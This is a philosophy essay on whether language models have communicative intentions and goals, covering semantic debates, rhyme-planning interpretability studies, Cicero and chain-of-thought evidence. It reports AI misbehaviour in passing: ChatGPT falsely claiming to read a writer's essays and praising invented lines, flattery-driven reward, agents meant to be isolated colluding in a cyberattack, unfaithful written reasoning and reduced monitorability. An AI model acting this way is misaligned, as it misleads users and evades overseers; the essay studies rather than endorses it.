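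It seems that something must make a string of letters belong to one language rather than another, but this need not be an intention of whatever produces the string. A printed sign in a Leeds car park with the words "Leave nothing in your boot" is in British English, though the machine that printed it intended nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that somebody intended the sign to be in British English. But then the intention of someone other than the model might also determine which language a language model's output is in.

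Their second premise is that language models lack even *implicit* intentions, which require no thoughts about conventions or communication. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment. If a thought containing the first concept leads her to say "bat", she implicitly intends to talk about the animal. Grice required much more than this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why language models don't have even this much:

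- A model breaks text into pieces called tokens, which need not be whole words, and gives each a numerical code. The code for "bat" is the same in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket.
- The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans. Nothing in the numbers marks them as language.
- Training adjusts the model to predict the next token. If the model intends anything, it intends to make that prediction.
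- When Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers facts about the subway and expresses them. A model calculates how likely each token is to come next and chooses one partly at random.

The first reason is correct only about the first step of processing. A modern language model starts with one code for each token, then changes it according to the surrounding text. Stone and Stojnić give the example of "racket". During training, the numbers that represent it near "tennis" and "serve" shift in a different direction from those that represent it near "din" and "banging", because this improves the model's predictions. They cite strong evidence that trained models distinguish fine-grained word senses in this way.

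The other reasons are also weaker than they look. Nerve impulses aren't marked as language either. What a process selects for doesn't determine what the resulting creature or system represents. For example, natural selection favours foxes that reproduce, but a fox chasing a hen wants the hen. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do show that language models process text very differently from Sita, but they define an implicit intention as a connection between an internal representation and an utterance. Whether models have such connections depends on what their internal states represent, which the training objective alone doesn't settle.

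Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that people can learn from a chatbot's output even if it is meaningless. They compare the output to an ant's trail that happens to spell out "A bat is stuck in the window." Someone who saw the trail would automatically read it as a sentence, but would admit, if asked, that it has no meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what the reader attributes to the trail *ersatz meaning*, and say that attributing it involves pretending that a competent speaker produced the marks. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." The user takes "bat" to mean the animal because this makes the answer relevant and likely to be true. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the user can gain knowledge from this answer even though there is no fact about which kind of bat the chatbot's word stands for.

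Stone and Stojnić object that people need the first statement to *criticise* chatbots. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It claimed to be reading "every word" and praised lines she had never written. To call these claims false, we have to treat them as claims with a meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that the claims are false on their most natural interpretation, as they do when describing chatbots' errors. This makes the criticism wordier, as Stone and Stojnić complain, but Guinzburg would still have been right not to trust ChatGPT. The fact that people criticise chatbots therefore only weakly supports the first statement. An account of where the meaning comes from would be a better reason to accept it.

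### Borrowing someone else's intentions

The second statement requires the chatbot itself to have the intentions. Someone who accepts the origin claim can reject this and still hold that meaning depends on intentions, as long as somebody else has them.

The intentions behind a chatbot's words might be those of its designers. A program that turns weather data into written forecasts may produce a sentence nobody has written before, but its designers arranged for it to write "rain" when the data show rain. Stone and Stojnić point out that a language model usually has no such data to put into words. No designer decided, for instance, that ChatGPT should refer to Guinzburg's essays as "those pieces".

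But designers can have more general intentions. Stone and Stojnić themselves note that the people who design a bank's form letter have never met the customers it addresses as "you". The designers only need to intend "you" to refer to whoever receives the letter. A chatbot's designers might likewise intend its sentences to mean whatever the rules of English make them mean. If Stone and Stojnić are right that these rules determine what pronouns and similar expressions refer to, this general intention would cover "those pieces" too.

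This defence of the origin claim has two weaknesses. A general intention to follow English doesn't determine which kind of bat a sentence is about, since English allows both. The intention also seems to make little difference, because the chatbot would produce the same sentences, and people would interpret them the same way, even if its designers had never thought about the matter.

The intentions behind a language model's output could also be those of the people who wrote its training text. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because Carson meant something by her words, even though the photocopier did not. The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald (2024) explored the idea that language models' output gets its meaning in a similar way, partly because models are sensitive to whether people could understand a text.

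Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have this sensitivity. They imagine that the people who wrote the training text spoke English\*, which has the grammar of English but completely different meanings. If the statistical patterns in the text were the same, the model would learn the same thing and produce the same output. But a photocopier would also produce the same copy whether the page was in English or English\*, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies usually have meaning. So this thought experiment doesn't show that a model's output can't inherit meaning. The comparison is doubtful, though, because a photocopier reproduces sentences that somebody wrote, while a language model often produces new ones.

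New sentences made of old words might get their meaning from those words, but new names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to rename a real historical figure and describe that person. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The description is recognisably of Robespierre, but the people who wrote the training text had not used this name for him, and GPT-4's designers had not planned it. As Stone and Stojnić report the argument, Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the name can refer to Robespierre only if GPT-4 intended it to. They do not claim that GPT-4 is conscious.

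Stone and Stojnić reply by imagining a friend who plays the same game. The friend writes a similar description of Marion Starlight but means to describe Paul Barras, another figure from the Revolution, and has misremembered the facts. Stone and Stojnić think the text is still about Robespierre, so a text can be about him without its writer intending to refer to him.

This is less obvious than they suggest. If the friend explained the mistake, one might reply, "Then you've got Marion Starlight's life wrong", which would make sense only if the name belonged to Barras. Even if they are right, the friend still intended to give somebody a name. The example shows at most that the name can end up belonging to someone other than the person the friend had in mind.

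Another answer fits the origin claim. Weather services choose storm names in advance. Suppose a computer automatically gives the next name on the list to a new storm before anyone knows the storm exists. The name still refers to that storm, because people intended the names to go to whatever storms came next. Whoever set GPT-4's task may similarly have intended the new name to belong to whichever figure the text described. In that case, the name can refer to Robespierre without GPT-4 intending anything. But this answer relies on someone having set the task, so it would not explain how a name could refer if a model coined it in a text that no person had asked for.

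### Words without intentions

Stone and Stojnić reject the second statement, and they don't appeal to anyone else's intentions in place of the chatbot's. They hold that an utterance is meaningful if it consists of conventional expressions with the right history and fits into a coherent conversation. A language model gets its words from people's use of them in its training text, so the words have the right history, which marks left by a wave would lack. A chatbot also answers questions and withdraws claims when users challenge them, which helps make its sentences part of a conversation.

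They compare this to chess. A chess program makes real moves, even brilliant ones, without intentionally following the rules. It is enough that its programmers designed it to conform to them. As Freire and colleagues point out, people may find it easiest to predict the program's next move by saying that it "wants" to protect its queen. But people can say that it has moved its bishop without first settling whether it really wants anything.

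Other philosophers also rely on a word's history. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) discuss Lucy, who first hears of the mathematician Peano from an unreliable website that credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, although her only belief about him is wrong. They argue that her contact with people who use the name is enough for her to refer to him, and that language models have such contact through their training text.

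Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must also intend to use the name as others do. If she called her pet aardvark "Peano", the name's history would be the same, but she wouldn't be talking about the mathematician. Stone and Stojnić would say that the aardvark has a new name that happens to be spelled the same way. This explains why the two uses have different histories, but something must still make the aardvark's name a new one. Stone and Stojnić attribute this to the circumstances in which Lucy introduces the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute it to a change in the concept that leads her to say "Peano", and they count the connection between the concept and the word as an implicit intention. This disagreement seems to be partly about what to call an intention.

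The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from Millikan's theory that sentences have functions. As Freire and colleagues summarise his view, a language model produces words by using a mapping between its internal states and the world, and this gives the words what he calls linguistic intentionality, meaning that they are *about* something. Freire and colleagues point out that the theory is neutral on whether the model uses the mapping intentionally, so it can't justify attributing mental properties to the model. This neutrality is what somebody who rejects the second statement needs, because on this theory the words can be about the weather even if the model has no intention to talk about it.

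To show how little their own view requires, Stone and Stojnić imagine three chatbots that would all have the same conversation with Guinzburg. People secretly write the first one's answers. The second finds relevant passages in a collection of texts and combines them by simple paraphrasing. The third is an ordinary language model. They hold that the sentences mean the same thing in all three cases, although the people behind the first have every kind of communicative intention and the second has no goals.

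If they are right, we can't infer that a chatbot has intentions from the fact that its sentences are meaningful. But the third chatbot may still have intentions, and something else about its talk could be evidence of them. Stone and Stojnić also set aside whether a chatbot *itself* means anything by what it outputs. This leaves open whether chatbots communicate in the strongest sense, which requires the communicator to mean something.

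### From an answer to an intention

Cappelen and Dever reject the third statement. Their argument begins with what people observe when they use a chatbot. Someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, and it understands the question and answers correctly. They then use connections between mental capacities to infer others:

- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
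- Anything that reliably and correctly answers varied questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and believes what it knows.
- Anything that answers questions performs speech acts, which are actions.
- Anything that performs actions has intentions.
- Anything that has intentions has the goal of realising them.
- Anything that can select actions to achieve goals, and answers to fit questions, can reason.

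They conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown" linguistic and cognitive agent. They claim only that the first item in each of these connections is good evidence of the second, not that the connections hold by definition. Similarly, if Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we can reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent person could be in that position.

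Some of the connections are hard to dispute. It would be strange to understand a question without knowing what its words mean, or to intend something without having any goal. Most philosophers also accept that people believe what they know.

The step from answers to knowledge is less secure. A railway website correctly answers thousands of questions about train times, but few people would say that it knows or believes anything. Cappelen and Dever argue that if a chatbot doesn't know what it tells us, its success looks like an unexplained fluke. But the website's database explains its success, and training on a great deal of mostly true text might similarly explain many of a chatbot's correct answers, whether or not we call the result knowledge.

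The website also raises a problem for the step from answers to actions. It answered the traveller's question in one ordinary sense without performing a speech act. If "answering" is meant in a stricter sense that excludes the website, the step is valid, but then people can't simply observe that ChatGPT answers questions, because they would already have to know that it acts.

The step from actions to intentions works well for people, with occasional exceptions such as the customer who answers a waiter's "Enjoy your meal" with "You too." But it applies only if we have already established that something is an action. The last step fails for the recording parrot if "selecting actions to achieve goals" includes saying whichever word has the highest stored value. If the phrase means representing a goal and working out what would achieve it, the step is almost trivial, but the parrot doesn't do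 this, and we would need evidence that ChatGPT does.

Cappelen and Dever would object that we can recognise an answer without first having a theory. They argue that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind, and they put our accuracy at well over 99%. People rarely mistake a refrigerator for a thinking thing or a neighbour for an object. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled people only briefly. A company vice-president who didn't know he was talking to it soon called the conversation ridiculous. By contrast, hundreds of millions of people have talked to ChatGPT at length and still think it understands them.

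Freire and colleagues reply that a more consistent conversation could be a stronger version of the illusion that ELIZA produced. People's good record of inferring intentions from conversation also comes mostly from cases in which only things with minds could hold one. If a bank clerk has spotted every forged note for twenty years by checking the watermark, her record is no longer a good reason to trust her once forgers learn to copy the watermark. Language models learn from human conversation, so they could reproduce the signs that people rely on even if they had no intentions.

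In a footnote, Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that if people detect minds by something that usually accompanies a mind, their judgments may not be reliable when one occurs without the other. They answer that people don't seem to rely on a particular kind of body, since they readily attribute minds to very strange creatures in fiction. But this doesn't help if people rely on conversation, which language models imitate. Jones could explain the knife by saying that he had found the body and picked up the weapon. We wouldn't have to believe him, but we would have to compare the two explanations. A fluent answer is evidence of an intention only to the extent that a system without one would be less likely to give it.

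Cappelen and Dever also try to explain how a chatbot could acquire aims. During training, settings that score well carry over more strongly into the next round than settings that score badly. They compare this to natural selection, which gives a heart the aim of circulating blood. They say that denying that training can create aims too would unfairly favour living things like us.

The comparison is reasonable, but a heart has a function rather than an end, because it doesn't represent the circulation of blood or choose a way to bring it about. If training gives ChatGPT aims in the same sense, answering questions is its function. To show that ChatGPT also intends to answer them, Cappelen and Dever have to rely on the connections between answering, acting and intending, so the training history isn't a separate argument for intentions.

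Even if Cappelen and Dever's whole argument succeeds, it doesn't show that ChatGPT has the intentions Grice described. Having the goal of answering a question doesn't require wanting the user to recognise that goal. Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever never explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions would be. The argument is therefore more direct support for the view that ChatGPT has goals than it is a refutation of the third statement.

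### What training rewards

Philosophers have defended the third statement in various ways. According to Freire and colleagues, Carlos Montemayor argued that GPT-3, an earlier model, had no communicative goals or motivations and could not take part in jointly purposeful activity. Attah replied that language models may have communicative intentions in a weak sense, involving "degrees of freedom within a system of choices". Freire and colleagues doubt that having many possible outputs is enough. They seem to be right, since adding slots to a roulette wheel would not bring it closer to having an intention.

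Stone and Stojnić look more closely at how engineers train chatbots. After a model has learned to predict text, people rate some of its answers. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict these ratings, and further training adjusts the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers highly. Stone and Stojnić argue that this training gives three reasons to doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions.

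The first is that a reward model scores texts, not what they convey. A speaker who wants to communicate that Canberra is the capital of Australia prefers words that convey this to words that convey something else. A reward model need not consistently score such words higher. Suppose it gives higher scores to answers that begin with "Yes" because the raters liked them. When a user says "Which is the capital, Canberra or Sydney? I think it's Canberra", the chatbot answers "Yes, it's Canberra." If Sydney were the capital, it would answer the same user with "Yes, it's Sydney." It gives the correct city in both cases, but the second "Yes" makes no sense because the user said Canberra.

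This is a good reason not to assume that every part of an answer is there to convey something. But what the training process scores can differ from what the trained system represents. Adams and Dickinson rewarded their rats just for pressing a lever, but the rats also learned which pellet it produced. A chatbot that gets high scores for certain texts could in principle also come to represent what those texts mean and what they achieve. The reward model helped shape the chatbot, as the experimenters shaped the rats, but it normally isn't running when the chatbot talks to a user, so we have to examine the chatbot to find out what it learned.

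The second reason is that choosing the best available option need not involve the kind of commitment Bratman describes. According to Stone and Stojnić, chatbots learn to make choices that come close to maximising reward, and it isn't clear that this commits the chatbots to any particular outcome.

That is correct, but it isn't clear that it *prevents* commitment either. A system with limited time may do better if it keeps to a plan, as people do. The second reason also counts only against intentions in Bratman's sense. A chatbot could have ends without commitments, like the predicting parrot, so a lack of commitment wouldn't show that its words serve no end.

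The third reason is that the reward reflects what a group of raters liked in the past, not what the present user thinks. An answer can be rated highly for reasons other than being understood or believed, such as being flattering. Stone and Stojnić also ask how Grice's requirement about recognising intentions could even constrain how a reward model scores texts.

Learning from some people doesn't stop a speaker from paying attention to others. A child whose parents praise her for saying "please" can later say it to get a stranger to help. So the raters' role doesn't show that a chatbot ignores the present user. The point about Grice is harder to answer. Even if a chatbot kept track of what a user believed, that wouldn't show that it intended the user to recognise any intention of its own. Stone and Stojnić also mention a continuing controversy over whether chatbots are ever sensitive to beliefs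 described in a text, or just exploit shallow cues. Of the three reasons, this one best supports the third statement, as long as "communicative intention" has Grice's sense.

All three reasons concern chatbots whose answers people rate. Engineers also train language models on long tasks in which the reward depends on a result, such as whether a program works. Stone and Stojnić discuss more capable systems only in a footnote, which covers systems that write out reasoning steps before answering and "agentic" systems that use other programs to gather material. They argue that these additions may make the output more coherent, but that the same reward model still guides the choice of words. They also think the additions make it harder to attribute communicative intentions to the system, because the basis of its choices becomes less transparent.

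Lack of transparency makes it harder to tell whether a system has intentions, but it isn't evidence that the system has none. The claim about the reward model also doesn't fit a system whose training rewarded results. Suppose such a system has to repair a hotel's booking program, and the reward depends on whether the program then handles dates correctly. The system asks an employee, "Which time zone do you use?" The question earns no reward by itself and is useful only if the answer helps to get the program working. Many differently worded questions would do equally well.

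This weakens Stone and Stojnić's first reason, because the training no longer rewards a particular text for sounding good and so favours questions for their effects. The second reason may also become weaker, because a long repair would probably go better if the system kept to a plan and ruled out changes that would undo its earlier work. The third reason still partly applies, because although the employee's understanding helps the repair, the reward doesn't depend on whether the employee recognises that the system intends to get an answer.

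A system trained on long tasks could therefore have a stronger claim to having ends than a chatbot trained only on ratings, without having communicative intentions in Grice's sense. But rewarding a system for a working program also doesn't guarantee that it represents that goal and asks its question in order to reach it. Perhaps asking about time zones led to reward in similar tasks, and the system now asks whenever dates go wrong, as the recording parrot says "juice". If so, it might still ask the employee after finding the time zone in the program's settings, when a system that asked in order to find out would have no reason to ask.

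## Evidence that language models pursue ends through what they say

An engineer who watches the hotel system ask "Which time zone do you use?" can see that the question is useful, but not why the system asked it. Evidence about language models bears on three separate questions:

- Does the model represent text that comes later than the words it is producing?
- Does it represent an effect that its words will have on a reader?
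- Does it choose those words because of that effect?

A system could work out a whole sentence in advance without representing anyone who might read it. It could also represent what the employee will probably answer without asking the question to get that answer, just as someone overhearing a conversation can guess how it will go without caring about the outcome.

### A rabbit at the end of the line

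In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls this *improvisation* and contrasts it with *planning*, in which the model selects "rabbit" in advance and produces each word so that the line will end with it. The finished couplet looks the same either way, so the researchers had to look inside the model. They used a second network to break down its internal activity into *features*, patterns that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model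 produced any of the second line.

This alone would not show that the features affected what the model wrote. But when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing both the final word and the words leading up to it. They also added a feature for an unrelated word, "green". After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model normally wrote about the peaceful night, but with the added feature it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases in a random sample of 25 poems.

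The meadow is the most interesting part of this result because it sets up a word the model has not yet produced. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

### Which models plan, and how far ahead

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) divide planning into two parts in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. In *forward planning*, an internal representation causes a particular word to appear later. In *backward planning*, the same representation also makes the model produce words that prepare for that word. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would continue with "is" whatever the capital was, so this is not backward planning.

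They tested backward planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. The test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. The smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Switching off the features for the planned word made the models worse at choosing "an". Making those features five times as strong often corrected wrong choices.

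The couplets gave weaker results. When Hanna and Ameisen pushed the larger models towards a new rhyme, the models produced it about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words did, so there was little sign of backward planning.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found more evidence of planning. They altered the internal activity of 23 models at the end of a couplet's first line. One model then wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing". They also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had each model fill in the missing word. All the models supplied the original rhyme more often than chance, even though they couldn't see what the line was supposed to rhyme with, so the remaining words must have been leading up to it.

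These findings conflict less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, and the model can get the rhyme from it, whatever comes next. Deleting that line makes a small contribution from the other words easier to detect.

But Maar and colleagues usually altered activity at the last word of the first line, which may simply have changed which word the model rhymed with, as if someone had told a poet that the line ended in "night" and not in "wing". The line break is a better place to look for a plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that in larger models they could predict the coming rhyme from activity there. When they replaced this activity with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B produced the other poem's rhyme up to 63% of the time, but the change had almost no effect on any other model they tested. Most of these models therefore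 carried information about the later text at the line break but did not use it there.

Jacopin made a similar replacement in small models and got the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he replaced nothing. He also added a feature for a rhyming word at the line break while the model wrote the next line. The word appeared at the beginning of that line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. Because his models and tools were much smaller, he regards this as a limit on how widely Anthropic's result applies, not as a refutation.

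So some language models represent a later word and prepare for it, though how far ahead depends on the model and the task. Current chatbots may well plan further ahead, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is an old model and most of the other models studied are small. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that the kind of training matters. When a model learns by predicting existing text, the text supplies the correct "an" even if the model would have chosen "a", so the model is penalized little for failing to prepare. But a model that learns from rewards for what it writes has to continue from the words it has already written.

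### A rhyme is not a reply

The model produces the word "rabbit" itself, and the plan succeeds even if nobody reads the poem. But a reply has to come from another person, so the hotel system can't get its question answered by writing the employee's answer for her, although a language model could easily write one.

Still, the goal claim allows modest ends, such as the gossips' aim of telling a story well. Perhaps ending a line with "rabbit" is another. The model represents the word "rabbit" and writes "like a starving" partly because that phrase leads to it.

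The "green" experiment suggests that the model's means and ends are less orderly than that. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so someone trying to write a couplet would have a reason to abandon it, yet the model wrote a line to fit it. This isn't conclusive, because strong enough interference with a person's brain might have a similar effect. But even if the model does have the end of finishing its line in a certain way, that end concerns its own text. Preparing a word is not evidence of thinking about its effect on a hearer, just as it wasn't for the quiz contestants who had "James Bond" ready early.

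Finding that a model represents a *reply* would also not show whether it pursues ends through what it says. Language models learn from plays, interviews and online discussions, where predicting the text includes predicting replies. Halfway through a scene where a burglar asks a guard for the time, a model may already represent the guard's answer because this helps it continue the scene.

The rhyme experiments suggest a better test. If researchers could find the features that represent the answer a model expects from a user, they could change those features before the model asked its question. If the model then asked a different question that would get the new answer, this would be evidence that it was choosing the question to get that reply.

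### Representing somebody else's intention

A model could represent an effect on a reader only if it had learned something about minds from text. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting the next word sometimes forms a rough, partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's likely author. On his account, this representation then influences the model's output the way a person's own state of mind influences what she says.

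Andreas illustrates the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. Its A-type authors believe one set of propositions, its B-type authors believe another, and its O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author, but the author's type is not labeled. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles and then had it write its own. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the rest only with an O-type author. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

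The network learned to distinguish authors because this helps it predict what comes next. But Andreas denies that the network as a whole is an agent with communicative intent, since it doesn't even keep to one view of the world across articles.

Andreas's example with real text is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A single unit in it tracked whether a review was favourable, and could classify film reviews with 92% accuracy. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints. Andreas takes the unit to represent one aspect of a reviewer's communicative intention, the intention to express a certain attitude.

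The unit could equally well represent that the *text* is favourable. People who intend to praise a product nearly always write favourable text, so the reviews don't distinguish these interpretations. Neither interpretation includes a reader. Andreas himself describes communicative intentions as representing information that will cause other agents to act as the communicator desires, but nothing suggests that the unit represents what a customer will do.

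Another of his examples involves goals more directly. On a set of questions that people often answer wrongly online, a language model gave true answers about 38% of the time. This rose to 58% when the prompt said that a Professor Smith had answered after careful thought, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the added text gave information about the answers. The model apparently adjusted its answers to fit the author the prompt suggested, but it need not have represented a wish to inform anybody. It may have learned only that text like Professor Smith's contains fewer popular errors.

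Even a model that fully represented an intention might not have it. A novelist can choose every word of a blackmailer's letter for its power to frighten the victim without wanting to blackmail anyone. The novelist's end is to write a convincing novel, and a model that produced the same letter might have no end concerning anyone. In both cases, the other effects of an intention to blackmail seem to be missing. A real blackmailer sends the letter, waits for the money, and writes again if it doesn't come.

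This difference is clear when a model only writes fiction. If a model with an email account wrote the letter, sent it and followed it up, it would be much harder to say what was missing. Even if we called the intention "simulated", it would be just as good a guide to what the model would do next.

### Stable enough to have a goal

If a model takes on whatever intentions the text suggests, its behaviour may be too changeable to be explained by goals of its own. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models act on beliefs and desires. They think the crucial test is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal. A slight change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour, which they consider potentially the most serious threat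 to the idea that models have a psychology like ours.

A speaker with a stable goal may say different things in different circumstances. The woman who wants to know whether the shop is open would ask in French in Paris, and wouldn't ask at all if she could see customers going in. Her goal explains why her words change in these cases and why the colour of the passer-by's coat makes no difference. A test for goals therefore has to vary both relevant and irrelevant circumstances. A model's words should change with circumstances that matter to the supposed goal and stay much the same when only irrelevant details change.

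Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to reconcile goals with unstable outputs. One is that each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and the one writing a poem has no interest in chess. This is reasonable if the chess player keeps trying to win when the user rewords a request. But if its aims change with the wording within a single conversation, dividing the model into more agents won't help.

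Alternatively, one underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different outputs. But almost any answer can be described as an attempt to please somebody, so this explanation needs to yield predictions, for instance that the model will switch from praise to criticism once it has evidence that this particular user enjoys criticism. We would also need to rule out that training on raters' preferences made certain kinds of answer more likely without the model representing whether anyone is pleased.

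Goldstein and Levinstein think the best evidence that language models have goals comes from games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. In one experiment, an older version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had previously been the second player. A newer version didn't change its offers, but it asked for less as the second player if it had previously been the first.

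The models' offers changed after they had played the other role, which Goldstein and Levinstein take to suggest that language models can use game theory to deal with other agents. But having played the other role is relevant to a player's goal only if it taught her something about how people respond. If it didn't, the change looks more like instability than planning. In their 2026 paper, Goldstein and Levinstein still describe the evidence as "not decisive".

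### Moves first, messages afterwards

Meta built a goal into Cicero, an older system it presented in 2022, so nobody has to infer one from the conversation. Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then all move at once. In 40 games against people in an online league, it scored more than twice their average.

Cicero, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, used separate components to choose moves and write messages. The planning component predicted what the other players would do, and chose a move for Cicero and a move to suggest to the player it was writing to. A language model then wrote a message to fit both moves. If Cicero was playing France and the plan was for England to send a fleet to the North Sea, the language model received that plan along with the conversation so far, and it wrote a different message if the plan changed.

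Before Cicero sent a message, another component estimated how the recipient would respond and blocked some messages that would leave Cicero worse off, such as one that gave away an attack. Cicero therefore sent or withheld messages partly because of the moves it predicted the recipient would make in response. This is good evidence of means-end reasoning, even though the component that wrote the messages learned to do so by imitating human players.

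Cicero's ends were narrow. It planned moves for the current turn without modelling how a message might affect its relationship with another player ten turns later. It also didn't need the other player to recognise what it intended, so it fits the goal claim better than the recognition claim.

Ordinary chatbots, and most systems of agents that write to each other, have no separate component in which their designers can look up the plan. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and that many of them had joined in the same cyberattack. Their messages evidently could affect other agents, but coordination doesn't establish that each agent wrote in order to have that effect, since Skyrms's urn players also coordinate without intending to.

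### Reasons in writing

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. Suppose the hotel system writes, "The dates are wrong after midnight, so this may be a time-zone error. If I ask the front desk which zone they use, I can correct it," and then asks. Its notes include an end (correcting the error), a means (asking the question), and the effect the question should have on the front desk (getting them to name the time zone). If a human engineer had written these notes, they would be excellent evidence that the engineer asked the question in order to correct the error.

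Notes that a model writes before answering are better evidence of how it reached its answer than an explanation it gives afterwards. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones and carrying the one, the method taught in school. This was a plausible account of how someone might do the sum, but inside the model, some features had estimated the sum's rough size while others worked out its last digit. Notes written before an answer can at least influence it, because the model's later words depend on its earlier ones.

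But notes written before the answer can also mislead. Maar and colleagues mention experiments in which Miles Turpin and colleagues biased models towards a wrong answer. In one version, the correct answer to every example question was option A. The models tended to choose A for the next question too, and wrote reasons that didn't mention the pattern. Later research found similar behaviour in newer models that reason at length.

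Maar and colleagues interpret this as planning, arguing that the model must already represent the answer when it writes reasons that lead up to it. If they are right, the written steps are a means to an end, though not the end stated in them. But the biased examples remain in the prompt while the model writes, and they could push each step toward that answer without the model representing it in advance.

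Editing a model's written reasoning can test whether the reasoning affects what the model says. Someone could replace "I need to ask which zone they use" with "The settings say Paris" in the hotel system's notes and let the system continue. If it still asked about the time zone, the original notes probably weren't why it asked.

The absence of a plan from a model's written reasoning is also weak evidence that the model had none. OpenAI said in September 2026 that *monitorability*, roughly how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from evidence such as its written reasoning, had fallen in its model GPT-6 Astra. When monitorability falls, an observer who finds no plan has less reason to conclude that there was none. The fall doesn't mean that the model does less means-end reasoning.

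### Making the answer useless

The devaluation test doesn't depend on what a system writes about itself. The hotel system, an imaginary example with invented numbers, can illustrate how one might apply the test to a question.

Suppose a working program is worth 10 and a faulty one is worth 0. The system assigns a 60% probability to the hotel using London time and 40% to Paris time. Asking gets the right answer but interrupts a busy employee, which subtracts 1 from the value. Guessing London has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, while asking has a value of 10 − 1 = 9, so the system should ask.

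Then the manager changes the job so that the program only prints whatever date the guest typed in. The system can do this correctly without knowing the time zone, so the answer is now useless.

| | Value of not asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Program converts times between zones | 6 | 9 |
| Program prints the date as typed | 10 | 9 |

A system that asked in order to get the answer should now stop, even before it learns from experience that asking no longer helps, while one that worked like the recording parrot would still ask. This differs from letting the system find the time zone in the settings, where the answer would still be useful but the system could get it without asking, as in contingency degradation.

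Tests of language models need precautions that tests of rats don't. If the manager said "The time zone doesn't matter", a model might stop asking because people in its training text rarely ask about something they have just been told doesn't matter. So the manager should describe the new job and leave the model to work out that the answer is useless. The new job should also be unlike those in the model's training.

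The experiment also needs a comparison group, like the rats that Adams and Dickinson taught to dislike only the free pellets. In some runs, the manager could make an equally large change that leaves the time zone relevant, such as requesting the dates in French. A system that stopped asking about the time zone in those runs too might have been distracted by the new instructions. Because a model's output varies, one run would prove little. If the system asked in 90 out of 100 runs when the answer was useful and in 85 out of 100 when it was useless, most of its questions would still look like habit.

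A clear drop would be good evidence that the system asks in order to get an answer it can use. It would not show that the system thinks about the employee's mind, since it might treat her only as a source of information, like a settings file. To test this, one could tell the system that she started work this morning and that her colleague set up the program. If the system then directed its question to the colleague, it would be taking account of what each of them knows, much as the bonobos may have done when they pointed more for an ignorant partner.

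The experiment with toddlers suggests a test for something closer to Grice's intention. Suppose the employee misunderstands the question and says, "You want to know about breakfast? It's at seven, Paris time." The system now has the information it needs. If its only goal is the repair, it has no reason to correct her. If it still explains that it was asking about the program, it is behaving like the children who corrected an adult while already holding the toy. Training could also explain the correction, if the system's raters preferred answers that clear up misunderstandings.
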